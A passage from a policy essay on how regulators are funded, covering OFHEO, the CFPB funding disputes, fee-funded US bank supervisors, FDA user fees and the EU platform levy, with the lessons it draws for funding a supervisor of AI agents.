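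Congress set up OFHEO in 1992, inside the housing department, to check that the two firms were sound. In some ways it was quite independent. The president chose its director, with the Senate's consent, for a five-year term. Congress's audit office, the GAO, noted that the director could act against the firms without the housing secretary's approval.

OFHEO had much less control over its money. Each year it estimated its costs, and Congress approved an amount in a spending bill that also covered housing and veterans. OFHEO then collected that amount from the two firms, each of which paid in proportion to its share of their combined assets, according to the Congressional Research Service. Because taxpayers paid nothing, a low budget saved no public money, and the yearly vote served only to control the agency.

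In fiscal year 1997 OFHEO had a budget of about $15.5 million and about 85 professional staff. GAO's *Federal Housing Enterprises* (1997) puts the two firms' financial commitments at about $1.5 trillion, or roughly $100,000 for every dollar of OFHEO's budget. OFHEO had planned to examine all the main risks at both firms every two years but failed to do so. The GAO suggested that OFHEO might move people from other work into examinations. Congress was only partly responsible for the failure, because the GAO blamed staff departures and the few resources OFHEO gave its examiners, among other things.

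From 1999 to 2008, the two firms reported spending more than $164 million on lobbying, according to the commission that Congress later set up to investigate the financial crisis. That is about $16 million a year, slightly more than OFHEO's budget in 1997. Fannie Mae also opened dozens of local offices, where members of Congress could appear at announcements of new money for housing.

### The accounting examinations of 2003 to 2006

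On 4 June 2003, OFHEO told Congress that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were "financially sound and well-managed", a judgment later raised at a U.S. Senate hearing. On 9 June, OFHEO learned at the same time as the public that Freddie Mac's three top executives were leaving over its accounts. The company had understated past profits by about $5 billion, largely to make its earnings look steadier than they were.

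OFHEO's director, Armando Falcon, then turned to Fannie Mae. He needed Congress to approve the cost of the extra work. National Mortgage News, a trade publication, reported early in 2004 that Congress had approved $4.5 million for the investigations of both firms. The president requested another $7.5 million in his budget for the following year.

On 31 March 2004, OFHEO announced that Fannie Mae might have to correct its published earnings. The Senate Banking Committee was due to work the next day on a bill to reform the regulation of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Senator Christopher Bond, a Missouri Republican, chaired the subcommittee that wrote OFHEO's budget. National Mortgage News reported that he called the announcement a cynical attempt to influence the committee and asked the housing department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate OFHEO.

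That September the Senate Appropriations Committee approved $51.21 million for OFHEO. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Senate Bill Could Force Administration's Hand on Nomination of OFHEO Director* (2004), the committee also used the bill to press President Bush to appoint a new director. The Senate's version contained the extra $7.5 million but reserved 60% of the whole budget for licensed auditors and their support. OFHEO told National Mortgage News that it worried about losing discretion over how to use the money.

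In the same month, OFHEO published its finding that Fannie Mae had broken accounting rules, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on it in October. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Baker, told the hearing that he had earlier obtained figures on Fannie Mae executives' pay, and that within days the company's lawyer, Kenneth Starr, warned his staff that it would sue if he released them. Baker kept the figures private. He said this was because they weren't clearly relevant to his reform bill, and that the threat had not influenced him.

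According to National Mortgage News, the inspector general reported in November that Falcon had arranged for the release of critical findings about Fannie Mae, sometimes over his chief examiner's objections, but had acted within his authority. A US attorney declined to prosecute over an alleged leak to the press. Senator Kit Bond said in his office's press release, *HUD IG Report Exposes OFHEO Attempt to Overstate Fannie Mae Problems* (2004), that OFHEO's leaders had abused the public trust. In a report on a spending bill, negotiators from both houses then urged the president to replace Falcon and his deputy. The bill also raised OFHEO's budget by half, to $59.2 million, according to National Mortgage News.

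Despite Fannie Mae's lobbying, the Securities and Exchange Commission largely agreed with OFHEO about the accounts in December 2004, and the company's chief executive left. In May 2006, OFHEO published its full report on the roughly $10 billion accounting scandal, and Fannie Mae agreed to pay a $400 million penalty. OFHEO testified that a programming error from 1983 had put loans in the wrong accounting category for 21 years before the company found it. OFHEO had been supervising the company for about half of that time.

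CFO (2006) reported OFHEO's conclusion that Fannie Mae had quietly enlisted Bond, who twice asked for an investigation of OFHEO in 2004. The account comes from an agency that Bond had attacked, and he may have sincerely believed that it was misusing confidential information. But according to National Mortgage News, four Republican senators took the possibility of obstruction seriously enough to propose a study of whether Fannie Mae's executives had lobbied to block the examination.

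By then Congress would have found it hard to refuse OFHEO money, because Freddie Mac's errors were large and public. The yearly vote on OFHEO's budget had done more damage earlier, when few voters had heard of the agency and it could not finish its routine examinations. A supervisor of AI agents would likewise need most of its money before an accident, when legislators could refuse funding without attracting much attention.

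### New funding, weeks before the takeover

The Congressional Research Service's *Improving the Effectiveness of GSE Oversight* describes four bills from 2003 and 2004 that would have replaced OFHEO and broadly aimed to free the new regulator's levies from annual appropriations. None became law. In April 2007, OFHEO reported that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac "remain a significant supervisory concern", according to ALTA's *OFHEO Releases Annual Report to Congress* (2007).

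On 30 July 2008, with house prices falling and both firms losing money, President Bush signed a law that replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Congress no longer votes on how much the regulator collects. Under *12 USC 4516*, the agency's director charges the firms enough to cover its reasonable costs and may collect extra for a working capital fund, the kind of reserve that Quintyn and Taylor recommend.

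The government took control of both firms on 7 September, less than six weeks later. Together they owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages. The Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion, and the firms have since paid it more than that in dividends.

Better funding earlier might have helped OFHEO notice more problems, but it probably would not have prevented the takeover. Congress had written the low capital minimum into law, and the firms lobbied hard to keep it there. After the accounting scandals, OFHEO made them hold 30% more than the minimum. In March 2008 it reduced the extra to 20% so that they could buy more mortgages while other lenders were retreating. In July its director, James Lockhart, still described both firms as adequately capitalised, which they were by the legal definition. Even an AI supervisor with plenty of engineers would have a similar problem if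 a company's allies in the legislature had written a weak cap on agents' orders into law.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's money

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 to protect customers of banks and other lenders. The Senate committee behind the Dodd-Frank Act cited OFHEO's experience when it explained why the new agency should be funded outside the yearly spending bills.

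Each quarter, the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decides how much money the bureau reasonably needs and writes to the Federal Reserve, which must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings". The law originally capped the yearly total at 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The bureau can keep what it doesn't spend.

Two trade associations for payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at high interest rates, challenged this arrangement in court. They sued over a rule that limited how lenders could take repayments from customers' bank accounts. They argued that the bureau had no right to issue any rule, because the Constitution allows the government to spend money only under "Appropriations made by Law" and Congress had never voted on the bureau's budget. An appeals court agreed in 2022.

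The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Justice Thomas held for the majority that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from a stated source for stated purposes. The Dodd-Frank Act names the Fed's earnings as the source and the bureau's duties as the purpose. The Constitution limits money for the army to two years at a time, which implies that other money can last longer. The First Congress also let customs officers and the Post Office pay their costs from what they collected.

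Justice Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected that the bureau could indefinitely choose its own budget up to the cap and draw it from a body that doesn't depend on Congress for money either. He warned that the majority's reasoning would let Congress allow other agencies to fund themselves permanently, giving up its main check on them.

Congress still had a check and used it in July 2025, when Republicans cut the cap from 12% to 6.5% in a budget law. They had first tried to cut it to zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian disallowed that, as she did the attempt to close the Office of Financial Research. Mondaq's *Fed Transfers Funds To CFPB For Agency Operations* (2026) gives the maximum for fiscal year 2026 as $466.8 million. The old percentage would have allowed about $860 million.

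### A director who would not ask

In February 2025 Russell Vought, who ran the White House budget office, became acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. He told staff to stop nearly all their work, and told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the spring quarter because it had about $712 million in reserve. The reserve should have made the bureau more secure, but it gave Vought a reason to request no money. The administration also planned to dismiss up to 90% of the staff, but Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked mass layoffs in March.

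The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's money began to run down, and in November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, gave it a new reason not to request more from the Fed. The law funds the bureau from the Fed's "combined earnings", and the Fed had made losses since September 2022 because it was paying more interest than its bonds earned. The office concluded that "combined earnings" meant profits after interest, so the Fed had no earnings to transfer. A Fed that took in $100 and paid $110 in interest would have combined earnings of $100 if the term means revenue, but below zero on the office's reading.

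The Fed had gone on paying the bureau during its losses until Vought stopped asking. Mondaq lists the following amounts.

| Quarter | Money from the Fed |
|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | $104.2 million |
| October to December 2024 | $248.9 million |
| April to June 2025 | $0 |
| October to December 2025 | $0 |
| January to March 2026 | $145 million |
| April to June 2026 | $75.8 million (requested) |

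Judge Jackson rejected the new reading on 30 December 2025, and Vought asked for $145 million ten days later. Two more federal judges reached the same conclusion in March and September 2026. National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026) reports that Judge Ann Aiken, in the September case, found that "earnings" ordinarily means revenue before expenses. She also noted that the office's reading deducted interest but no other costs, and that it would make the bureau's funding rise and fall with interest rates.

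The other side also has an argument, since companies often use "earnings" to mean profit. Lawyers at Ballard Spahr, a firm that follows the bureau closely, think Judge Jackson was wrong. One of them, Kaplinsky (2026), suggests in *CFPB Does An About-face On Its Funding From Fed* that Vought may have dropped the dispute because the Fed was making a profit again, in which case the definition no longer mattered.

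Judge Aiken also ruled that the director must request what the bureau needs, but the law leaves the amount to the director's judgment. When Vought requested $75.8 million in April 2026, he wrote to the Fed's chair that the bureau could manage on a "significantly smaller budget" and that he was asking only because of the injunction (Kaplinsky, 2026, *Vought Requests $75.8 Million For CFPB For 3rd Quarter Of Fiscal Year*).

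The bureau had about 1,723 employees before the cuts, and 1,174 when its managers drew up a new plan to keep 556. In June 2026, an appeals court refused to let that plan go ahead and sent the case back to Judge Jackson (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court*, 2026). In July, Jackson agreed to wait so that a new director could look at the plan first. The president's nominee, Brian Johnson, a vocal critic of the bureau, cleared the Senate Banking Committee on a party-line vote in September (Williams, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*, 2026), but the full Senate does not appear to have voted on his nomination by early December. Vought has left, and Mark Paoletta, previously the bureau's chief legal officer, is running it in the meantime.

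Both parties want to change how the bureau gets its money. In June 2026 all eleven Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to restore the bureau's full funding and lock it in (Berry, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*, 2026). In September the House Financial Services Committee voted 28 to 21 for a Republican bill that would put the bureau under yearly appropriations. The bill would also end the bureau's right to keep unspent money, according to Mondaq's *House Financial Services Committee Approves Proposed CFPB Reform Bill* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, so the Republican bill has little chance next year, and President Trump could veto the Democratic one.

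### The case for a yearly vote

The bureau can fine a company, ban its products and order it to repay customers. In a democracy, people who think an agency abuses such powers should be able to challenge it through their elected representatives. James Madison wrote in 1788 that control over public money was the most effective weapon a constitution could give those representatives. Andy Barr, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, complains of the bureau's "vague rules, limited accountability".

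If Congress doesn't vote on an agency's budget each year, opponents who want to change the agency have to pass a law, which takes both houses, the president's signature and usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. A majority of voters could turn against the agency and still be unable to change it for decades, because the Congress that created it made its funding permanent. An agency that needs a new appropriation each year has to keep persuading a majority in Congress that it deserves one. Its leaders come to hearings prepared, because the members questioning them decide next year's budget.

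Congress had reasons for its treatment of OFHEO beyond punishing it for doing its job. The inspector general found that Falcon had overruled his chief examiner about releasing information, and rumours about a company's accounts can cost innocent shareholders a lot. Reserving money for auditors was a reasonable response to an accounting scandal, even if the 60% requirement was too rigid. The legislators who wanted Falcon removed also increased his agency's budget by half.

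*Slaughter* has strengthened the case for appropriations. A president can now dismiss the heads of almost any agency, and if the agency also has permanent funding, Congress has no easy way to restrain it. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose director accused Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud, is already in that position. A president might order an AI supervisor to suspend the ordering agents of a company that had criticised him, but not those of a friendlier company. Congress could stop a permanently funded supervisor only by passing a law over his veto, whereas one house could refuse to approve the money if the supervisor were funded yearly.

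Most of this argument depends on Congress as a whole paying attention, and few members do. A subcommittee writes each agency's budget, and its chair can have great influence over an agency that other members rarely think about. As with Stigler's oil quotas, the company with the suspended agents cares intensely about the supervisor's budget, while the customers who might one day find no milk don't know that the subcommittee exists. The call to replace Falcon appeared in a report attached to a very long spending bill, where very few voters would see it. Congress can also cut permanent funding by ordinary law, as it did in 2025, and a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

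### What neither kind of funding protects against

A yearly appropriation would not have protected the consumer bureau from Vought, because presidents can also decline to spend money that Congress has approved. A 1974 law restricts this, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration hold back about $4 billion of foreign aid while the case continued. Judge Aiken thought that Vought's refusal to request money violated the separation of powers, because Congress had decided that the bureau should have a source of funds and he had in effect overruled that decision. The bureau's funding from the Fed gave her a clear duty to enforce, so it protected the bureau at least as well as a yearly vote would have.

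Legislators designing an AI supervisor could close the gap that Vought used by requiring a fixed payment every quarter, from a levy or a central bank, whether or not the supervisor's head asked for it. The legislature could review the sum every four or five years. A company with suspended agents could not then get the supervisor's budget cut within months, and voters would still get a regular say. A sum that Congress approved for five years would outlast one presidential term, which would limit what a hostile president and Congress could do together in their first year.

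But funding an agency doesn't make it use the money. Judge Jackson could keep the bureau's staff in their jobs because the law lists duties that the bureau must carry out, but she could not choose its cases. According to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift in the Bureau's Regulatory* (2026), in the year to June 2026 the bureau closed about 40% of its pending investigations, ended 16 orders against companies early, and began one new public enforcement case.

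## Supervisors paid by the firms they examine: US banking and drug approval

A supervisor that charges the firms it examines costs taxpayers nothing and can avoid a yearly vote on its budget. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that half of the regulators it looked at are funded entirely by fees, and it considers neither choice universally right or wrong. But firms that pay a supervisor may gain influence over it. American banks could take their fees to a different supervisor, while American drug makers, who have no other supervisor to choose, renegotiate the terms of their fees every five years.

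### Banks that choose their supervisor

An American bank needs a charter, a licence to operate, from either its state or the federal government. The charter determines who examines the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, examines banks with a national charter. State banking departments examine state-chartered banks, together with the Federal Reserve for banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for those that haven't. Until 2011 the Office of Thrift Supervision, also part of the Treasury, examined thrifts, savings banks that must keep most of their money in home loans.

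The OCC gets nearly all its income from assessments, which it collects twice a year and which rise with a bank's size. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded the same way, and most state banking departments also charge fees. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge state banks for examinations, because they have other income. When a national bank switches to a state charter, the OCC loses that bank's assessments.

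Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues write in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013) that small banks tend to prefer state charters, partly because the fees are lower, and that state departments often advertise how accessible they are. Large banks also switch charters. JPMorgan Chase and its predecessor moved their main bank from a national charter to a state one and later back.

Defenders of this system say that competition leads supervisors to trim unnecessary rules and that a bank can leave a tyrannical supervisor for another. The second argument has become stronger since *Slaughter*, because state departments are the only bank supervisors that no president can influence by dismissing their heads. Critics include Arthur Burns, who warned in 1974, as chairman of the Federal Reserve, that supervisors would compete by being lax.

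### Countrywide changes its charter

In 2006 the OCC supervised the bank owned by Countrywide Financial, the biggest American mortgage lender, and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. That November, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006), Countrywide announced it would give up its national charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter. The Office of Thrift Supervision would then oversee both the bank and its parent.

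The company said it wanted a single main regulator, but becoming a savings bank had other attractions. Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006) pointed out that national banks faced stricter capital guidelines. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the commission that investigated the financial crisis found that the OCC had been looking harder at Countrywide's property appraisals. The Federal Reserve had also criticised option adjustable-rate mortgages, which let borrowers pay less than the interest due, so their debt grows.

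The Office of Thrift Supervision approved the conversion of Countrywide's bank to a thrift on 5 March 2007, and it took effect a week later. Angelo Mozilo, Countrywide's chairman, said the new charter "aligns the regulatory supervision of the company with our strategic objectives", according to National Mortgage News. As an example of what had changed, HousingWire, summarising another publication, reported that the old supervisors had made Countrywide take an immediate charge when it eased the terms of an existing loan.

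The switch probably did little to cause Countrywide's collapse. The company had made many of its worst loans before March 2007, and by January 2008 it had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. The more lasting harm may be to the supervisors that a firm leaves, because they learn that they can lose a large bank's fees by pressing it. The cautious official in the first section feared blame for an unpopular order, so she waited until a disaster was 5% likely before giving it. If she also minded losing the company's fees just as much, she would wait until the disaster was 10% likely.

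In 2010, Congress barred banks under a formal enforcement order from switching between national and state charters unless the supervisor that issued the order raises no objection. A bank that expects an order can still switch before it is issued.

### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual was the largest thrift under the Office of Thrift Supervision. From 2003 to 2008 it paid the office at least $30 million a year, 12% to 15% of the office's revenue, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. If the bank had switched to a charter under another regulator, the office would have lost that revenue.

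From 2005 the bank moved from ordinary mortgages into riskier ones. *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson* (Thorson, 2010) presents the findings of a joint inquiry by the inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC. About 90% of the bank's home-equity loans and 73% of its option adjustable-rate mortgages relied on incomes that borrowers stated without proof. Outside brokers brought in many of the loans, and in 2007 the bank had 14 employees to oversee more than 34,000 brokers.

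Examiners spent 17,285 hours on the bank in 2003 and more than 31,000 in 2007, and they repeatedly criticised its lending standards. In 2005 they warned that a strong market might be hiding the risk. Yet every year from 2001 to 2007 the office rated the bank 2, "fundamentally sound", on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It relied largely on the bank's managers to track whether they had fixed the problems, and even used the bank's own software to track the examiners' findings. It took no enforcement action on safety until 2008, after large losses had begun, and Thorson calls the two actions it then took very weak.

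The office lowered the bank's rating to 3 in February 2008 and to 4 on 18 September. It closed the bank a week later, after depositors had withdrawn $16.7 billion in eight days. JPMorgan Chase bought the business for $1.89 billion, so the FDIC's insurance fund lost nothing. Without a buyer, the failure would have emptied the fund, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

The FDIC, which would have paid for that failure, was Washington Mutual's backup supervisor and judged the bank more harshly. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* describes how the thrift office repeatedly tried to stop the FDIC from downgrading the bank. When the FDIC's chair, Sheila Bair, told the bank that a downgrade was likely, the thrift office's head, John Reich, wrote to his deputy: "I cannot believe the continuing audacity of this woman." The FDIC had its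 own reasons to be strict, but they were closer to the public interest.

It is unclear whether the fees caused the leniency. The Senate investigators found that the office treated banks as constituents, and The Regulatory Review links this to the office's dependence on their money. The timing is consistent with that link, but there are other possible explanations. The office's job included encouraging a competitive thrift industry, and many supervisors misjudged house prices. The office also charged weaker banks higher fees, so downgrading a bank would have brought in more money as long as the bank stayed under its supervision. The Federal Reserve didn't need Silicon Valley Bank's money, but it was also slow to act there.

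### Different supervisors, same bank

Banks choose their supervisors, so comparing banks under lenient and strict supervisors can't show whether leniency causes failures. If state-chartered banks fail more often, the reason may be lax examiners, or risky banks may have chosen state charters for other reasons.

Agarwal and colleagues found a way around this in a 2014 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. A 1994 law allowed state and federal examiners to alternate at state banks, so that no bank faced both in the same year. The examiners switch every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks, regardless of the bank's condition. The researchers could therefore compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010.

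| Change in a bank's rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

When a bank moved from a state to a federal examiner, its rating worsened by about a third of its typical variation. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners have the most discretion. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less, but their lending did not grow more slowly. Some banks tidied their accounts before the federal examiners arrived, so the true gap may be larger.

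States whose examiners were especially lenient had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay government aid after the 2008 crisis. These are correlations across states, which differ in many other ways. But leniency towards a particular bank also predicted later trouble at that bank.

The design shows that who examines a bank matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fees. State departments differ from federal agencies in their funding, staff and ties to the local economy, and the rotation changes all of these at once. When the researchers compared states, they found that local unemployment was the strongest explanation for leniency and that a shortage of money and skilled staff also mattered. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job. The banks in the rotation were also mostly small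 and healthy, unlike Washington Mutual.

Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, study the fees more directly. The fee on each extra dollar of assets falls once a bank passes certain size thresholds. Banks just above and just below a threshold are otherwise much alike, so if the way leniency varies with size also changes there, the fee is the most likely cause. They conclude that supervisors are more lenient towards banks that pay them more, and that these banks respond by borrowing more and taking more risk.

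This paper comes closer to identifying the effect of money than the rotation study does, but its evidence comes from banks near the thresholds. It doesn't show how a supervisor would treat one firm that paid an eighth of the supervisor's budget. It also doesn't show whether examiners themselves think about fees or whether their managers set a lenient tone. It is a working paper, so its result deserves less confidence than the rotation study's.

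Congress then provided a different test by abolishing the Office of Thrift Supervision. In July 2011 its thrifts, roughly a tenth of all American deposit-taking institutions, passed to the OCC and the FDIC. Granja and Leuz (2022), in *The Death of a Regulator*, find that these thrifts then reported more loan losses and replaced more directors and executives. Under the stricter supervision, they increased their lending to small businesses by about 10% compared with other banks in the same counties, though those with below-average capital reduced it.

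The OCC is also funded by assessments, so its stricter approach shows that a fee-funded supervisor can be tough. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) find in *Supervising Failing Banks* that supervisors foresee most bank failures with high accuracy, so ignorance was not usually what kept them from acting.

### Fees for reviewing drugs

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and can't turn to another agency. Taxpayers paid for the reviews until 1992. The agency had too few reviewers, and manufacturers and patients, especially people with AIDS, complained about the wait. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge manufacturers, and Congress has renewed the arrangement every five years since.

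Manufacturers accepted the fees because delay cost them more. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million, but a successful drug can earn that in a day or two. In return, the agency agreed to aim to act on 90% of urgent applications within six months and 90% of ordinary ones within 12 months, later shortened to 10. A rejection counts as acting, so the agency can meet these targets without approving a drug.

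The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that the FDA has relied more on fees over the decades and that critics worry about its incentives. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. Two rules guard against Congress withdrawing its own support: the agency can spend the fees only if Congress appropriates them, and it can collect them only while Congress keeps its own contribution above a minimum.

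The GAO reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access under the act had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn had caused a loss of about 56,000 years of life, even on very pessimistic assumptions.

The amount of money the FDA received may have affected the speed of drug reviews more than its source did. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2003 that review times fell as the FDA's staff grew, whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. Congress might have achieved the same speed without fees by spending as much from taxes, but it had not been willing to do so.

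*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008), examined whether the targets had harmed safety. After 1992, approvals bunched up in the weeks before each deadline. The paper compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline group, and the odds of a later severe warning on the label were 4.4 times as high.

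Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). Drugs still under review in the last weeks before a deadline may also be the difficult cases, since reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early. FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study had used wrong dates for some drugs, and that the association was no longer statistically significant with the right dates. Carpenter and his co-authors redid the analysis and stood by their main finding. In 2012, Carpenter published a longer study with other colleagues that again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

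In 2008 Mary Olson linked faster reviews to more serious side effects, while Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no such link once they allowed for how novel each drug was. There is a real possibility that deadlines reduce drug safety somewhat, though deadlines at a tax-funded agency could do the same. The fees matter here because they gave manufacturers a say in setting the deadlines.

That influence extended to how the FDA could spend the fees. For the first ten years, it could use them only to review drugs before approval, not to monitor for harm afterwards. In 2002 Congress allowed some spending on monitoring during a drug's first years on the market, and in 2007 it removed that time limit. An AI supervisor funded on similar terms might have plenty of engineers to test a new ordering agent but none to notice if half the country's grocers adopted it. It could then miss failures that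 spread between agents, because these would appear only after release.

### Four sources of dependence

The bank and drug cases involve different kinds of dependence, and a single agency rarely has all of them.

| Feature | Office of Thrift Supervision | FDA drug reviews | Compulsory levy on AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can firms choose another supervisor? | Yes, by changing charter | No | No, if one body covers every firm selling in the country |
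| Does one firm pay a large share? | Yes, 12–15% from Washington Mutual | No | Probably |
| Do firms help to set the terms? | Mostly informally | Yes, in formal negotiations | Depends on the law |
| Must the legislature renew the fees? | No | Every five years | Not if the law is permanent |

A compulsory levy deals best with the problem of firms choosing their own supervisor. If every company that sells agents in a country must pay the same body, none can punish that body by moving its fees to a rival. The law would have to define payers by what they sell rather than by the licence they hold, or a model's maker could sell through a reseller and leave the reseller to pay the levy. A company could still threaten to leave the country, and that threat would be more believable in a small market than in a large one.

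A compulsory fee can still expire. The current drug fees run out at the end of September 2027, and in 2022 Congress renewed them on the last possible day. Without a renewal, the FDA would have to lay off reviewers, so everyone involved has a reason to accept the proposed terms. Manufacturers also want to avoid a lapse, because it would slow their own applications. By contrast, an AI firm under investigation would lose nothing if its supervisor's money ran out. A permanent levy would avoid this problem, provided that the existing amount stayed in place whenever legislators reviewed it and couldn't agree.

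Firms may also influence a compulsory levy by helping to write its terms. Payers were deeply involved in drafting some American fee laws, according to a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 2023), which advises federal agencies on their procedures. Some of the laws it covers fix the amount or a formula, and others aim to recover the full cost. Legislators can consult AI firms about how to measure their size, because the firms hold most of the information, but should not let them help decide how the supervisor spends the money.

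Concentration is the hardest problem to remove, since a few companies make most of the leading models. How much it matters depends on how the law calculates the levy. If four firms have revenues of 400, 300, 200 and 100, a levy of 1% of revenue raises the 10 that the supervisor needs. If the supervisor then suspends the largest firm's agents and that firm's revenue halves, the levy raises only 8, so the supervisor's own enforcement has cut its budget by a fifth.

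The law could instead fix the total at 10 and divide it according to revenue, as the Bank of England Levy divides the Bank's costs among firms according to their liabilities. After the suspension, the largest firm's bill falls from 4 to 2.5 and the others' bills rise from 3, 2 and 1 to 3.75, 2.5 and 1.25, so the supervisor still collects 10. The higher bills would annoy the rivals slightly, but they would probably gain more by taking the suspended firm's customers. Charging each firm on its average revenue over the previous three years would make the change more gradual.

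The government could also collect the levy itself and pay the supervisor a fixed sum. The Federal Reserve charges large bank holding companies for their supervision but passes the money to the Treasury, so it gains no revenue by pleasing them. For an AI supervisor, this would work only if the law required the Treasury to pay the supervisor. Europe's levy on large online platforms, which also falls on a small number of companies, has led to disputes over how to calculate each company's share.

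## Europe's levy on large online platforms

The EU has charged the largest online platforms for their own supervision since 2023. Its Digital Services Act sets rules on illegal content and other risks for platforms and search engines, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the strictest rules itself. The fee avoids two weaknesses of the American fees, because companies cannot choose a different supervisor and no legislature has to renew it. But a cap limits each company's bill to a tiny share of its profit, so the same formula would raise little or nothing from an AI developer that loses money.

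### How the Commission works out each bill

The strictest rules apply to services that the Commission has designated as reaching at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The list grew to 28 services in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, counts nearly half of the companies on the list as non-American, including TikTok and the German retailer Zalando.

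The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the calculation:

1. By the end of June, the Commission publishes an estimate of what supervision will cost next year, including staff, outside experts and software.
2. It divides that total among the services by their number of monthly users. A service with 45 to 55 million users has a weight of 1, and each further 10 million adds 0.2. A company with several services, such as Google, pays for each of them.
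3. It caps each company's bill at 0.05% of its worldwide net income (the profit left after all costs) in the previous financial year. If the company belongs to a group, the whole group's profit counts.
4. It adds whatever the capped companies don't pay to the bills of the others, again by number of users, and repeats this until it has allocated the full cost.

Suppose supervision costs €50 million and there are three platforms.

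| Platform | Monthly users | Profit last year | Share by users | Cap | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | €100 billion | €20 million | €50 million | €38 million |
| B | 100 million | Loss | €20 million | €0 | €0 |
| C | 50 million | €24 billion | €10 million | €12 million | €12 million |

B made a loss, so its cap is zero and its €20 million share is split between A and C in the ratio 2 to 1. That would raise C's fee to €16.7 million, above its cap, so A pays the excess as well. A therefore pays almost twice its original share, though it has no more users than B and may be no harder to supervise.

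Preliminary figures in Bloomberg News' *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023) showed Amazon and X paying nothing in the levy's first year, because both had reported a loss for 2022. Amazon's revenue in 2022 was $514 billion. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta were due to pay about €31 million of the €45.2 million total. Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* put Google's part at €22 million, almost half of the total and a much larger share than Washington Mutual paid of its supervisor's income.

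Before the rules took effect, CCIA (2023), a trade association for technology companies, asked the Commission not to charge services for amounts above other services' caps. Meta and TikTok raised a similar objection in court challenges to their bills, which SiliconANGLE (2024) put at about €11 million and €3.9 million. They have a point, because X takes a lot of supervising. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, the first fine under the Act. But the cap protects struggling companies from bills they can't afford, and the Commission can recover its full costs only if others make up the difference.

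If a company doesn't send its accounts, the Commission presumes that the company's share is below its cap and charges it in full, so a company can't lower its bill by keeping its accounts secret. This rule would be worth copying for AI developers, several of which are private companies.

The fee brings in money reliably but adjusts slowly. The Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 to cover its costs in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it recruited staff later than planned, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The law requires it to deduct the €15.7 million surplus from its cost estimate for 2027, so it can't build up the reserve that Quintyn and Taylor recommend. If a crisis pushed costs above the estimate in 2026, the platforms would not cover the shortfall until they were billed at the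 end of 2027. A supervisor of AI agents might need extra engineers within days, so it would need a reserve or a government loan.

In 2025, the levy paid for supervision work equivalent to about 138 full-time jobs, nearly four times the size of the Commission's unit for evaluating frontier AI models in the summer of 2026.

### The lawsuits

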